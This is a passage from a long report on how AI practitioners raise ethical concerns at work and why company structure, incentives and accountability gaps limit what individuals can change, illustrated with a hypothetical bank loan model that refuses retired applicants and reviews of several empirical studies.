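| She could lose her job or visa | Very little | Nearly all of the risk |

In the earlier calculation, training can raise the chance that speaking up succeeds and reduce its downside. If the data scientist's chance of success rose from 25 to 35 per cent and the downside fell from 3 to 2, the expected benefit would be 3.5, which is more than the downside, so she would speak up. A modest course could plausibly achieve this, and it would matter most for people who are already close to speaking up.

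Suppose an employee values fixing a problem at 10 and, on the same scale, weighs the risk of losing her job at 12. She would stay silent even if she were certain to persuade the head of lending. Only a change in what she risks could alter her decision, such as a manager with a record of protecting people who object, savings to live on, or legal protection for whistleblowers where it applies.

Teaching confidence without changing anything else is also risky. A student may leave the course sure that a well-prepared concern will get a fair hearing, then join a company where it won't. If her earlier caution was accurate, the training has made her more likely to speak up and suffer for it.

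## What happens to concerns that engineers raise

When an engineer raises a concern, the outcome seems to depend heavily on how much she is asking her employer to give up. The most detailed evidence is in *It's about power*, for which Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what had worried them at work, what they did about it and how it ended.

Their survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses. They advertised it on Twitter, programmers' message boards, chat channels about software ethics and the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow, and at a developer meetup. They first asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a software system they were asked to contribute to. They also asked what respondents did, whether and how their concerns were resolved, and what made it easier or harder to act. The researchers left "ethical" undefined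 so that people could describe worries that a fairness checklist would leave out. They then interviewed 21 of the respondents, for 41 minutes on average.

Respondents had been coding for an average of 17 years, and most lived in North America or Europe. Only one interviewee worked for a technology giant at the time. The study wasn't limited to AI, though most interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind.

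Seventeen people described concerns about military uses of their work, most often software for steering autonomous drones. Fourteen were worried about privacy, including one who worked on a product that collected customers' location data but didn't use it. Thirteen wrote about advertising, including a website that told shoppers an item was almost sold out when it wasn't. Eleven had worked on surveillance, such as software to check whether shelf-stackers stayed on task. A fairness toolkit could help an engineer correct a biased loan model, but it is little use to someone who objects to building military drones at all.

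These numbers don't show how common each concern is among engineers, because people chose to take part and some came from channels about ethics. The study also can't show how often concerns succeed, because engineers are probably more likely to remember resigning in disgust as an ethical matter than filing a bug report that led to a quick fix. The researchers heard only the engineers' side of each story, sometimes long after the event.

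### From a bug to the whole business

Widder and colleagues sort concerns into four levels by scope, meaning how much of the organisation's aims a concern calls into question. The table adds a hypothetical equivalent at the bank for each level.

| Scope | Case from the study | What would resolve it | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | An error in a crane-safety simulation | Correcting the error | A coding slip records every pension as zero |
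| Feature | An app that tracks workers through their own phones | Changing or dropping one function | The model counts months in the current job |
| Product | A model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | Ending or drastically changing the product | The bank uses its model to sell loans to people who can't repay them |
| The organisation's purpose | A payday lender | Changing or closing the business | The bank makes most of its money from such loans |

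A company usually wants its software to work, so reporting a bug helps it do what it already intended. Objecting to a feature also means objecting to the decision of the manager or client who asked for it. Objecting to a whole product threatens a contract or a source of income. When the concern is about the company's entire business, there may be nobody inside the company who could agree. The engineer at the payday lender thought there was no point in raising his concern, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

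The link between scope and difficulty is partly true by definition, since closing a business is harder than correcting a line of code. Widder and colleagues also don't count outcomes at each level, so the pattern comes from their reading of the cases. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, one respondent thought that companies outside the technology industry neglect even bugs as long as the software more or less runs.

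The gap in the loan model is partly a bug and partly a design choice. Nobody at the bank meant to refuse retired people, but somebody chose the employment input on purpose, and removing it would take time and make the model less accurate. The data scientist would probably have more success calling it an error in how the model measures income than calling it age discrimination, though the second description may be just as accurate.

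### Technical fixes and business arguments

In one case, an engineer reported a suspected problem in simulations of lifting cranes, at a time when several high-profile accidents had made everyone nervous. The company investigated thoroughly, found a data-entry error and corrected it.

The same engineer had a very different experience with an insurance client, who wanted software that rounded down a property's GPS coordinates when checking whether it was eligible for cover. The rounding would have wrongly denied some people insurance, and the engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, took that seriously. He suggested adding a third result, besides yes and no, to flag properties right on a boundary for further checks. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

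His ethical sensitivity can't easily explain the difference, because he noticed and raised both problems. In the crane case, the people in charge were already afraid of the harm he described. In the insurance case, the harm would have fallen on homeowners, and the client had no evident reason to fear it.

A manager may agree with a concern but still refuse to approve a fix. Another engineer's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed a geofence, a virtual boundary that would switch off tracking when someone left the site. His manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the geofence was too much work and wouldn't approve it. The fourth step in the chain, a decision-maker's agreement, therefore requires both accepting the concern and approving the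 work to address it.

Some engineers left out the ethics and appealed to their employer's interests. One machine learning researcher worried that his project on facial identification, which means working out who is in a picture, could lead to bias and surveillance. He was less worried about verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person and is easier to build. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed for identification, and they switched the project to verification.

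That is one of the clearest cases in the study of an individual changing a design. But his managers had accepted an argument about staffing, which would no longer hold if they hired more people. They could then return to identification without going back on anything they had agreed to.

An engineer in the humanitarian sector took the opposite approach, quoting the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers. The engineer was concerned that a job-matching service didn't vet employers properly, and urged the managers to spend more on checks or slow down. The engineer described a director's response to an ethical concern as a warning that "your career here is like pretty much over". One success and one failure don't prove that arguments about resources work better than arguments about principle, but other interviewees also reported presenting ethical concerns as business ones to win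 support.

### Refusing, threatening and leaving

Some engineers refused to do the work, often without telling anyone. One respondent, whose task was to get email past spam filters, deliberately built a poor system. Another only pretended to finish. Refusing secretly may delay a harmful product, but the employer never hears the objection and may just blame the programmer.

Others asked to move to a different project. Seniority helped, as did working somewhere with many other projects, and one company let anyone opt out of military work. One respondent who moved wrote that he hadn't stopped the original project but hadn't contributed to it either.

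An ultimatum puts more pressure on the employer. An engineer working on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told a manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reassessed whether the update was necessary. The threat probably worked partly because a manager who overruled him would have had a hard time explaining the decision if a patient then died. Another interviewee said that the effect of an ultimatum depends on the individual's leverage, and that managers take it more seriously when they could lose many employees at once.

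Resignation had mixed results. One contractor walked away from a contract, and the company hired someone else. He came to think he would have been in a better ethical position if he had taken the work and done it badly. The contractor who raised the debt-model concern, however, was the only person on the project with serious software skills, and the client was already struggling to put its existing models into use. This contractor couldn't imagine the client deploying the work after the resignation, but didn't know for certain.

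The engineer who had proposed the geofence also resigned from a project, and later heard that the client had cancelled it. He reasoned that a resignation makes a consulting firm look unable to manage its work. The project was probably the tracking app, in which case his resignation may have achieved more than his technical fix had. But clients cancel projects for many reasons, and he wasn't there when this client decided.

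Many respondents tried to avoid the problem by turning down job offers or ignoring advertisements. They generally found this easier than resigning, although it could mean giving up a high salary or interesting work. Avoiding the problem was harder for people who had already specialised. One respondent who built war-fighting simulations found that this experience appealed most to other companies in the same industry.

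Engineers who avoid jobs over ethical concerns change a product only if the employer can't find enough other people to build it. Their absence may also leave the employer with staff who are less likely to object.

### What the successes have in common

In the crane, facial identification and hospital cases, the person in charge risked something by refusing or gave up little by agreeing. Correcting a data-entry error was less trouble than another crane accident. Facial verification was easier than facial identification. By refusing, the hospital's managers risked harm to patients and a confrontation with an engineer who was prepared to lose his job. But the geofence required extra work, and the manager had nothing obvious to lose by refusing it.

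This can be written as a rule to set beside the engineer's own decision about whether to speak. A decision-maker agrees to a change if

*L* > *K*

where *L* is what she expects to lose by refusing and *K* is what the change will cost her. Scope mostly affects *K*, because wider concerns require more expensive changes. Scarce skills affect *L*, if the engineer is prepared to leave. Suppose that on some common scale the head of lending puts the cost of a three-week delay at 8 and the risk from keeping the employment input at 3. She will refuse. If the data scientist can cut the delay to one week and reduce the cost to 2.5, the head of lending will agree without changing her mind about age discrimination at all.

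The rule is an inference from a handful of cases, which the researchers chose to illustrate different points, and it is easy to fit such a rule to past events. It also leaves out managers who agree because an engineer has convinced them that something is wrong. Widder and colleagues describe no clear case of a manager giving up something valuable for that reason alone, but engineers with such managers may have had less reason to answer the survey.

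A narrow scope is evidently not enough to get a concern acted on. The tracking feature was narrow, and so was one engineer's request that a company make its virtual-reality software usable with one hand and offer more skin colours. The engineer pointed out that a well-known competitor had already done this, but was told that nobody had asked for it.

### Money, visas and friendly bosses

When Widder and colleagues asked what had made it harder to act, one respondent wrote only "Money". Others mentioned families to support and high prices. People found it easier to object if they had savings, few debts or no dependents. One interviewee had recently received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed his pay. The parents of the engineer who quit over the insurance software had promised not to let him end up on the street.

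Visas also limited some people's choices. One interviewee said that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie permission to stay to a job, often have only a short time to find new work before they must leave the country, so they may have to take whatever is available. He said he would leave a job only if he had another lined up.

Workplace culture had less predictable effects. People found it harder to speak up under hostile or authoritarian managers, and easier where there was trust and they could meet executives privately. But some found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. The researcher on the facial identification project said that working remotely had helped, because he felt less connected to his manager and cared less about what the manager thought.

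Having a concern dismissed could also affect how people approached their next job. The engineer from the crane and insurance cases was once so distressed by an assignment that he threw up in the car park before work. After the insurance client and his own manager had both dismissed his concerns, he tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that it would be easier to leave if he was asked to do something unethical.

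### Quiet resistance by UX professionals

Most of these engineers confronted somebody or left. *Values by Design Imaginaries* (Wong, 2020) describes slower and less visible methods. Richmond Wong, who later led the study of 27 toolkits, interviewed 12 user experience (UX) professionals at large technology companies and attended industry meetups around San Francisco. UX professionals study the people who use a product and design how they interact with it. They usually advise product managers, who make the decisions.

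In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong calls these professionals' methods "soft resistance" because they challenge some of a company's priorities while relying on others, especially profit. One researcher worried that workers would be miserable using a product all day, but told product managers that it could damage the company's reputation. Another kept an "ethical debt tracker", a list of recommendations the team had put off, in the team's existing bug-tracking software, which let her bring them up again.

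These tactics resemble the argument about short staffing, and they had modest success. A designer who campaigned for transgender inclusion said that colleagues had changed their views on gender and that other product teams now asked for advice on features.

The failures are more informative because some involved people with formal power. At one business software company, an accessibility team reviewed every release and could block it until the designers made it usable by disabled people. Some designers resented this and called the team the "accessibility police". The company eventually took away the team's power to block releases. Its reviews became voluntary, and it could comment only on accessibility, not on design. One designer thought it was almost impossible to separate the two.

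Wong attributes this partly to the team's failure to seem helpful and pleasant while enforcing the rules. That may be unfair, since any group that can delay a launch will annoy people, however polite it is. Either way, a team keeps its authority to make such decisions only as long as its superiors are willing to protect it.

In another of Wong's cases, which closely resembles that of the tracking app, a researcher was uneasy about business software that let employers track their workers by GPS. She kept raising the issue and thought of two changes, telling workers when tracking was on and making the default location less precise. But she never formally recommended either one, and wondered during the interview whether she should have pushed harder. The engineer with the geofence did propose a specific change and was still turned down. A concern can therefore stop before anyone asks for a decision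 or after the decision-maker says no.

In the best-known case in Wong's study, a woman he calls Francine learned that one of her company's clients was involved in harming migrant families at the US-Mexico border. The client wanted help making its software more accessible. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter saying that this work violated their personal values. Some co-workers replied that refusing might harm the client's disabled employees. A senior executive essentially answered "do your job" and worried that anyone might start refusing work based on their values. The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

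Francine was glad that she didn't have to do the work, but frustrated that nobody had dealt with the harm. She had framed her objection as a matter of personal values because that seemed safest, but this made it easy for management to satisfy her conscience without changing anything else.

In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) returns to this case and observes that Francine had done what ethics tools are meant to help people do, which is identify a problem and voice it. Wong concludes that researchers should put less effort into tools for individuals and more into the processes, communities and laws that determine whether anyone has to respond. The argument persuasively explains why Francine failed. But the accessibility team had a formal process that could stop a release, and the process lost that power, so a better process would also need protection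 from the people it inconveniences.

Other research on similar roles is mixed. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that people employed specifically to work on AI ethics sometimes have enough power to introduce new practices and get products changed, but it warns against relying too much on them without robust regulation. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) recommends that UX professionals build their small acts of resistance into something larger, but accepts that bigger changes may have to come from above.

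### Who can pause a project

Interviews with 40 developers of AI systems, also from 2022, give a more optimistic picture of individual power. The interviewer found them mainly through LinkedIn and asked whether they could pause a project, or pull a module from production, so that somebody could investigate a potential harm. Seventeen said they could. Another 13 could take the problem to a manager but not act directly, and seven had no such authority. The other three were not asked.

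Of the 37 who answered, slightly under half said they could stop the work themselves. Seven mentioned cases where developers had halted a project for ethical reasons. Most accepted that authority should depend on seniority and thought they had much less of it once a system was in use.

These findings may differ from Widder's because the questions were different. Widder and colleagues asked people about a concern they had actually had, while these developers mostly described what they could do if one arose. To protect the developers from their employers, the interviewer also asked them not to discuss specific projects, so there was little chance to compare the authority they said they had with what had happened. It is also easier to get a pause than a change. The data scientist at the bank might be able to hold up a release for a day while she checks her figures, but still have no say over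 the three-week delay.

The same interviews suggest that developers often overlook some of their own power. They make many choices that seem technical but affect people, such as which data to discard or how to balance a fairness measure against a safety measure. One developer said these hard choices happen "on the ground". The toolkit assumption is most plausible for choices like these.

### Newer evidence on outcomes

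Olson and colleagues' survey also gives a more hopeful account than Widder's. Of 181 respondents, 68 said an employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Yet only about a quarter of those who answered the question about results said their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

Both accounts could be accurate. Olson and colleagues asked about influence in general, which would include getting a manager to improve an app's colour contrast. Widder and colleagues asked for a story, and people tend to remember serious ones. If employers mostly accept small requests and refuse large ones, a survey about frequency will show engineers having more influence than a collection of memorable cases will. Olson and colleagues didn't record the scope of each concern, so their data can't confirm this.

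Engineers can also resist concerns that their colleagues raise. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) examined an organisation with well-structured governance for responsible AI and a supportive team to run it. Most practitioners outside that team ignored the assessment templates or treated them as paperwork. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. An engineer who raises a problem there may have to convince her colleagues before it reaches a manager.

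*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following concerns to their outcome. It traces 43 public disputes over AI systems through news reports, official statements and legal documents, rather than relying on one person's memory. Most of the disputes involve members of the public, campaigners or regulators, but some involve employees, such as the staff protests that halted Google's contracts for Project Maven, a US military programme.

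Success in these disputes was often partial or reversible. Organisations resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to complain, defending the algorithm, keeping information secret, or delaying and making tactical concessions. Francine's employer did something like the last of these when it hired the contractor. But Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection would not include a data scientist's conversation with her manager.

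It can also be hard to tell whether a concern caused the change that followed it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed research and industry sources on why organisations decide against building an AI system or abandon one, and compared the reasons with cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. Besides resistance from employees, the reasons include poor data, high costs, weak support from leaders, legal worries and customers who don't want the product. Their cases show that organisations often stop for reasons unrelated to ethics.

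If an engineer objects to a project and it is later cancelled, the reason may therefore have been the budget rather than her objection. But practical reasons like this may also help her, because a project with an ethical problem often has other weaknesses too. The researcher who objected to facial identification found a weakness in his team's staffing, and his managers were willing to act on it.

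## How company structure and incentives limit what individuals can change

AI practitioners are more aware of ethical problems than they were in 2019, but most studies still report that companies put other priorities first. Deng and colleagues describe this pattern in an August 2026 review of 161 empirical studies, covering research up to August 2025. The studies concern responsible AI work, meaning work inside an organisation on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency or accountability of its AI systems.

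### More awareness, same low priority

In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs until researchers asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in newer studies can usually explain why these things matter, even if somebody else is responsible for them. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that 26 people took part in both rounds, and they describe a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. People who agree to a second interview about ethics three years later may not be typical, but this comparison does follow the same individuals.

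Jobs and tools have changed too. In the early studies, developers often found biases by chance, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. Since 2023, researchers have met more people in dedicated roles and more teams with an established procedure for testing fairness. Deng and colleagues also found growing use of toolkits, which is hard to reconcile with Hollanek and colleagues' report that industry rarely uses them. They may disagree partly about what counts as a toolkit, since a code library fits into an engineer's ordinary work more easily than a pack of cards.

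Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Most of the papers published since the start of 2023 report this too. Only 54 papers came out before then, so even if all of them reported low priority, at least 67 of the 107 later papers (63 per cent) must have as well.

If lack of awareness had been the main obstacle, the complaint should have faded as awareness spread. It has persisted, which suggests that wider awareness has not been enough. This persistence doesn't show what would have happened without the extra awareness, or that company structure is the cause. The studies relied mostly on interviews and rarely on experiments. Their samples were mostly Western, and only nine papers included participants from Asia.

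Complaints could also stay constant while conditions improve, because people who know more about fairness will notice neglect they would once have missed. Getting "less priority than other AI development" is also fairly weak evidence of neglect, since software testers and technical writers would probably say the same about their own work.

A stronger argument for toolkits is that practitioners who are aware of a problem may still lack the skill to fix it. More than 120 papers also report that practitioners lack the expertise or training to do responsible AI work well. For example, some people try to remove bias by deleting the sensitive column from their data. If the data scientist at the bank deleted age but kept the employment input, the model would still refuse retired applicants. A good toolkit could prevent that mistake, but a company that gives this work low priority is unlikely to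 pay for much training in it.

### Policies that stop short of the product

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does day to day. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations under outside pressure adopt formal structures that make them look legitimate, while their work carries on much as before. For instance, a head teacher can announce a policy to improve lessons but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it.

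In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, workshops and webinars. They had approached more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the most tightly controlled workplaces.

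Later theorists distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In *policy-practice* decoupling, people don't follow the policy. In *means-ends* decoupling, they follow it, but it has little effect on the outcome it was supposed to produce. Suppose the bank announces that it will check every lending model for gaps between age groups. If no one runs the check, the decoupling is policy-practice. It is means-ends if the data scientist runs the check and reports the six-point gap, but the model still launches on schedule and the retired applicants are no better off.

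A checklist can help with the first kind of decoupling, because it reminds people to do what the policy requires. It has much less effect on the second kind, means-ends decoupling. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this kind, partly because its results are hard to measure.

Companies had this problem long before AI. In *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), Ruster cites a study of the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies. Most had adopted low-cost measures such as a code of ethics, but the extent to which they implemented these measures varied widely.

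Decoupling needn't be cynical. Ethics staff sometimes get products changed, so Ali and colleagues consider the common accusation that companies are "ethics washing", or exaggerating their concern for ethics to look good, too simple. They object instead that success depends on who happens to be involved. The gap between policy and practice may also be narrowing, since Deng and colleagues describe companies replacing voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits.

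### Who controls the product

Most product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about were friendly. One ethics worker, Kate (a pseudonym, like all names from this study), summed up the usual response as "I'm happy to help you." Some teams became defensive or treated ethics as somebody else's problem, but outright hostility was not the usual obstacle.

The ethics workers mostly lacked the authority to require a change before launch. Product managers had more authority, because they assembled the people and money for a project and decided what there was time for. A former engineer called Morgan said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to let the ethics team interfere with a launch. *Minimum Viable Ethics* similarly describes the mandate and decision-making power of AI ethics teams as precarious.

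It is easy for a product manager to agree with an ethical concern until someone asks for three weeks to address it. A whole team can therefore recognise an ethical issue, sincerely regret it and launch anyway, which is a problem for the toolkit assumption.

Senior managers' ignorance of ethical problems can also limit change. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said he had never noticed an ethical issue near or after a launch, because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Greater ethical sensitivity might have made a difference here, because Siva had the authority to act on it. Yet hardly any of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied were for people in his position.

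Siva may not be typical of people with authority. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. Those in oversight roles, such as product managers, generally reported more familiarity with ethical principles than others, although familiarity varied more within roles than between them. People may overstate their familiarity, and someone who knows a principle may still miss a case where it applies. Still, the result counts against the idea that engineers see the problems and managers don't know about them.

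Even professional auditors often lack the power to get problems fixed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. Some of these auditors may have had only one recommendation ignored, so the share of recommendations ignored could be much lower.

### Staff, time and launch dates

A decision-maker who agrees with a concern still needs staff to address it. Deng and colleagues found repeated reports of severely understaffed responsible AI teams. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to the main model first, which leaves few people to test its fairness or explain its outputs. Product teams also set the timetable and budget, so reviewers often have time for only a superficial check.

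In a hypothetical case, the bank's two reviewers have 440 working days a year between them to review 240 new or updated models, or less than two days for each. If a proper review takes ten days, they can do 44, about 18 per cent of the models. A toolkit that helps engineers notice more problems would lead them to send more requests to the same two reviewers. Some of those requests would be more urgent than the ones they replaced, which is a benefit, but the reviewers could still do only 44 proper reviews a year.

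These limits seem tighter in start-ups, because they are under pressure to survive and rarely employ anyone specifically to work on ethics. Baldwin and colleagues also found that people in government and mid-sized companies described stronger ethical frameworks than people in smaller or less structured organisations.

A shortage of time does more damage when teams have launch dates to meet. In Ali and colleagues' study, company leaders set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams then tended to consult the ethics staff late, for example after training a model but before releasing it. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that no one was antagonistic, but they told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

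Ethics workers had better experiences when teams came to them while still working out what to build, because their suggestions could then shape the product. But an engineer usually can't decide when her company holds an ethics review. If the review comes a week before launch, even a perceptive engineer may raise a problem that is no longer practical to fix.

### What companies measure and reward

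Many technology companies organise their work around a "North Star" metric, a single measure of success such as monthly users, and set smaller targets for each team. Managers then judge employees by their contribution to those targets. An ethics worker called Dave told Ali and colleagues that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way".

Suppose the bank judges the head of lending on launch dates, the volume of new loans and the share of borrowers who default. None of these measures the gap between older and younger applicants. Fixing the gap might eventually increase lending, since the bank would approve retired people who repay. But it would certainly delay the launch by three weeks, and the slightly less accurate model might approve a few more borrowers who default. Even if she cared about retired applicants, she would still have to explain to her boss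 why she missed a target.

Ethics workers often tried to solve this by creating their own metric, with mixed results. James, an intern at a company that made money from user engagement, had to measure whether slowing the platform down would make it more responsible. He needed concrete evidence that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, but he never saw any that met this standard. The existing policy didn't have to meet it, so the company kept pursuing engagement.

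Metrics can also reduce a question of fairness to a number. When one ethics worker recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked him whether the threshold they had to reach was 80 or 85 per cent. The question was sensible for engineers with a release to finish, but often neither the law nor the research had a clear answer.

Some fears about metrics are exaggerated. Dave found that making a model fairer didn't make it less accurate in practice, although product teams had assumed it would. That is one person's experience, and at the bank the fix does reduce accuracy slightly. But a toolkit that measured the loss could at least show teams how large it is, so they wouldn't have to rely on a vague fear.

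Rewards were already a clear problem before the pandemic. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on their responsible AI projects alone, and 11 did the work outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews. To protect the company from harm, some investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and risked their promotions by doing so.

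Interviewees said their organisations usually acted only under outside pressure, especially from disastrous publicity. One tactic was to ask in a meeting what would happen if the American investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. When people raised fairness with colleagues, a typical response was "Whose job is this?"

One remedy is to reward responsible AI work. Deng and colleagues found that good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, which has helped them persist with a laborious task. But Ruster notes that some organisations in the study by Rakova and colleagues had overcorrected with incentives so rigid that they put people off. Some interviewees in that study also thought that misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics.

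### Persuading people without authority

Companies often respond to ethical criticism by putting someone in charge of ethics. In a 2019 paper that Ali and colleagues build on, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called these people "ethics owners". They described three beliefs in the technology industry that hinder ethics owners: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people rise to the top on merit, and that the market should decide what succeeds. All three make it harder for an ethics owner to persuade a company to abandon a profitable product.

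Ali and colleagues looked more closely at daily work. They call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs", a term from research on people who change institutions from within. These employees had no authority of their own, so they had to find allies and win favours. Dave would ask who had the most influence on a team, then make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, had to judge how often she could message engineers without becoming a nuisance.

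These skills are useful, but they depend on personal relationships, which companies frequently broke up by reorganising teams. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. An ethics worker who had spent half a year winning a manager's trust could find that manager replaced and have to start again. A manager with formal authority over releases would lose less in a reorganisation, because the authority comes with the post.

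Informal influence also has limited reach. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their employer. Six replied, and only one had. Six acquaintances are not a representative sample, but product managers are the people whose decisions such a team would most need to influence.

Employees who do this persuading take a personal risk. If Dave found a serious problem close to a launch, he might have to tell a team to abandon its product, and he wasn't senior enough to make that decision. He feared he would "basically need to be the whistleblower", with nothing to protect him, and he left the company. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made international news. Ayesha felt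 that people who had experienced discrimination were also the most committed to the work.

When an ethics worker prevents a scandal, the company benefits, but the worker bears many of the consequences of annoying people along the way. Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk. Ethical sensitivity can make the imbalance worse, because the person who notices most problems has to deliver most of the bad news.

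The study relies heavily on the ethics workers' own accounts, and only four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. A product manager might say that some of the ethics workers' suggestions were vague, late or wrong. A company also has good reasons not to let every employee with a concern stop a release. The study is better evidence of how ethics workers experience their lack of authority than of how often their advice should have been followed.

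### When nobody sees the whole system

Instead of building its own model, the bank could buy data from one company and a scoring model from another. The data supplier records zero months in the current job for anyone without an employer, which is accurate. The model company treats a low number as a sign of unstable income, which is reasonable for most people of working age. By combining the two products, the bank would refuse retired people with steady pensions, even though neither supplier has made an obvious mistake.

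*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why a company that uses an AI system may not know about its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several technologies interact.

The data scientist might still find the six-point gap by testing the finished system. But she can't retrain the supplier's model, and she may not be able to see which input is responsible. She would have to persuade her manager to persuade the supplier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that poor records make it hard even to work out who has the power to fix a problem, and that each company can plausibly blame another.

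Working on only part of a system also affects how engineers see their responsibilities. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about what they call the AI supply chain, in which people build modules for others to use. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people accept responsibility only for the components they directly control. In Ruster's account, the engineers consistently acknowledged that harm could occur, but thought of it as "another person's job to address, always elsewhere". Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability.

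The engineers had noticed the harms, so more sensitivity alone wouldn't have helped much. Their reasoning was not just an excuse, since someone who writes a general-purpose image library can't inspect every product that uses it. But if everyone along the chain reasons this way, no one takes responsibility for a harm that comes from the combination of their work.

Accountability also becomes diluted inside a single company when several roles, teams or levels of management share it, as *No One to Blame* (2026) describes. Baldwin and colleagues found that managers and requirements analysts often led risk assessments, developers checked models for bias, and security staff concentrated on matters such as encryption. This division of labour could dilute accountability, and a problem outside all of these roles could easily go unexamined.

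Generative AI probably sharpens the division, because many companies now build products on other companies' large models. Deng and colleagues point out that the model's developers may have no access to data about the product's users, while the product's developers know little about how the model was designed. Most studies in their review concern older, predictive systems, and few look closely at supply chains. Deng and colleagues call for research inside leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different.

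Widder and Nafus suggest that engineers pass on what they know about a module's flaws, even if their knowledge is incomplete, and that customers write contracts that require this. The bank could require its data supplier to explain how it records pensioners. That seems practical, though the data scientist would need help from whoever negotiates the contract. Widder and Nafus's most ambitious proposal is to put good relationships with the people involved before code and growth, which few companies are likely to do because an engineer suggests it.

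### What has won resources

Companies sometimes spend more on responsible AI, and Deng and colleagues identify several things that have helped, including customer demand. In two of the studies they reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Customer demand is more persuasive than a general promise that ethics will pay off in the long run, because a manager can point to a particular sale.

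Regulation also helps practitioners, who use the risk of breaking the law to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business. This works especially well where a company already has a strong legal department. Even the prospect of a law can lead companies to create jobs and write policies. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics more seriously, particularly if it came with fines. They also hoped it would settle some hard questions about what counts as fair, but worried about rules that suited some products and not others.

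Pressure from customers and laws has limits. Customers may not be the people at risk; an applicant a bank has refused, for example, isn't its customer. Laws can also weaken, as Regulation B did in July. And a company may satisfy a vague law with committees and paperwork that leave its products unchanged. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and compare it to American employers' response to discrimination law, which was to build up human resources procedures, sometimes without much reform.

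Some companies have created formal reviews. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, which sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. They mostly liked it because it could catch problems that untrained colleagues had missed. Deng and colleagues found that such committees are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority or funding.

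Individuals can still change the structure around them. In several organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, volunteers investigated a model on their own initiative, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. One employee circulated screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to build support. These efforts may have done more good than fixing one model. But the employees used unpaid time and took some risk with their careers, so relying on such efforts is a poor plan for a company.

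### Which barriers tools can reach

Ruster compares the barriers to responsible AI with the remedies people propose for them, using a framework by Ehsan Nabavi and Chris Browne. The framework divides the places where someone can intervene in a system into four zones. The table adds an example from the bank for each zone.

| Zone | What changes there | Example at the bank | Do technical tools reach it? |
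|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The algorithm and its settings | Replacing the employment input | Yes |
| Process | Procedures and feedback | Comparing refusal rates by age before each release | Yes |
| Pathway | Rules, incentives and flows of information | Counting the age gap in the head of lending's performance review | No |
| Purpose | Aims and ways of thinking | Treating fair access to credit as part of the model's job | No |

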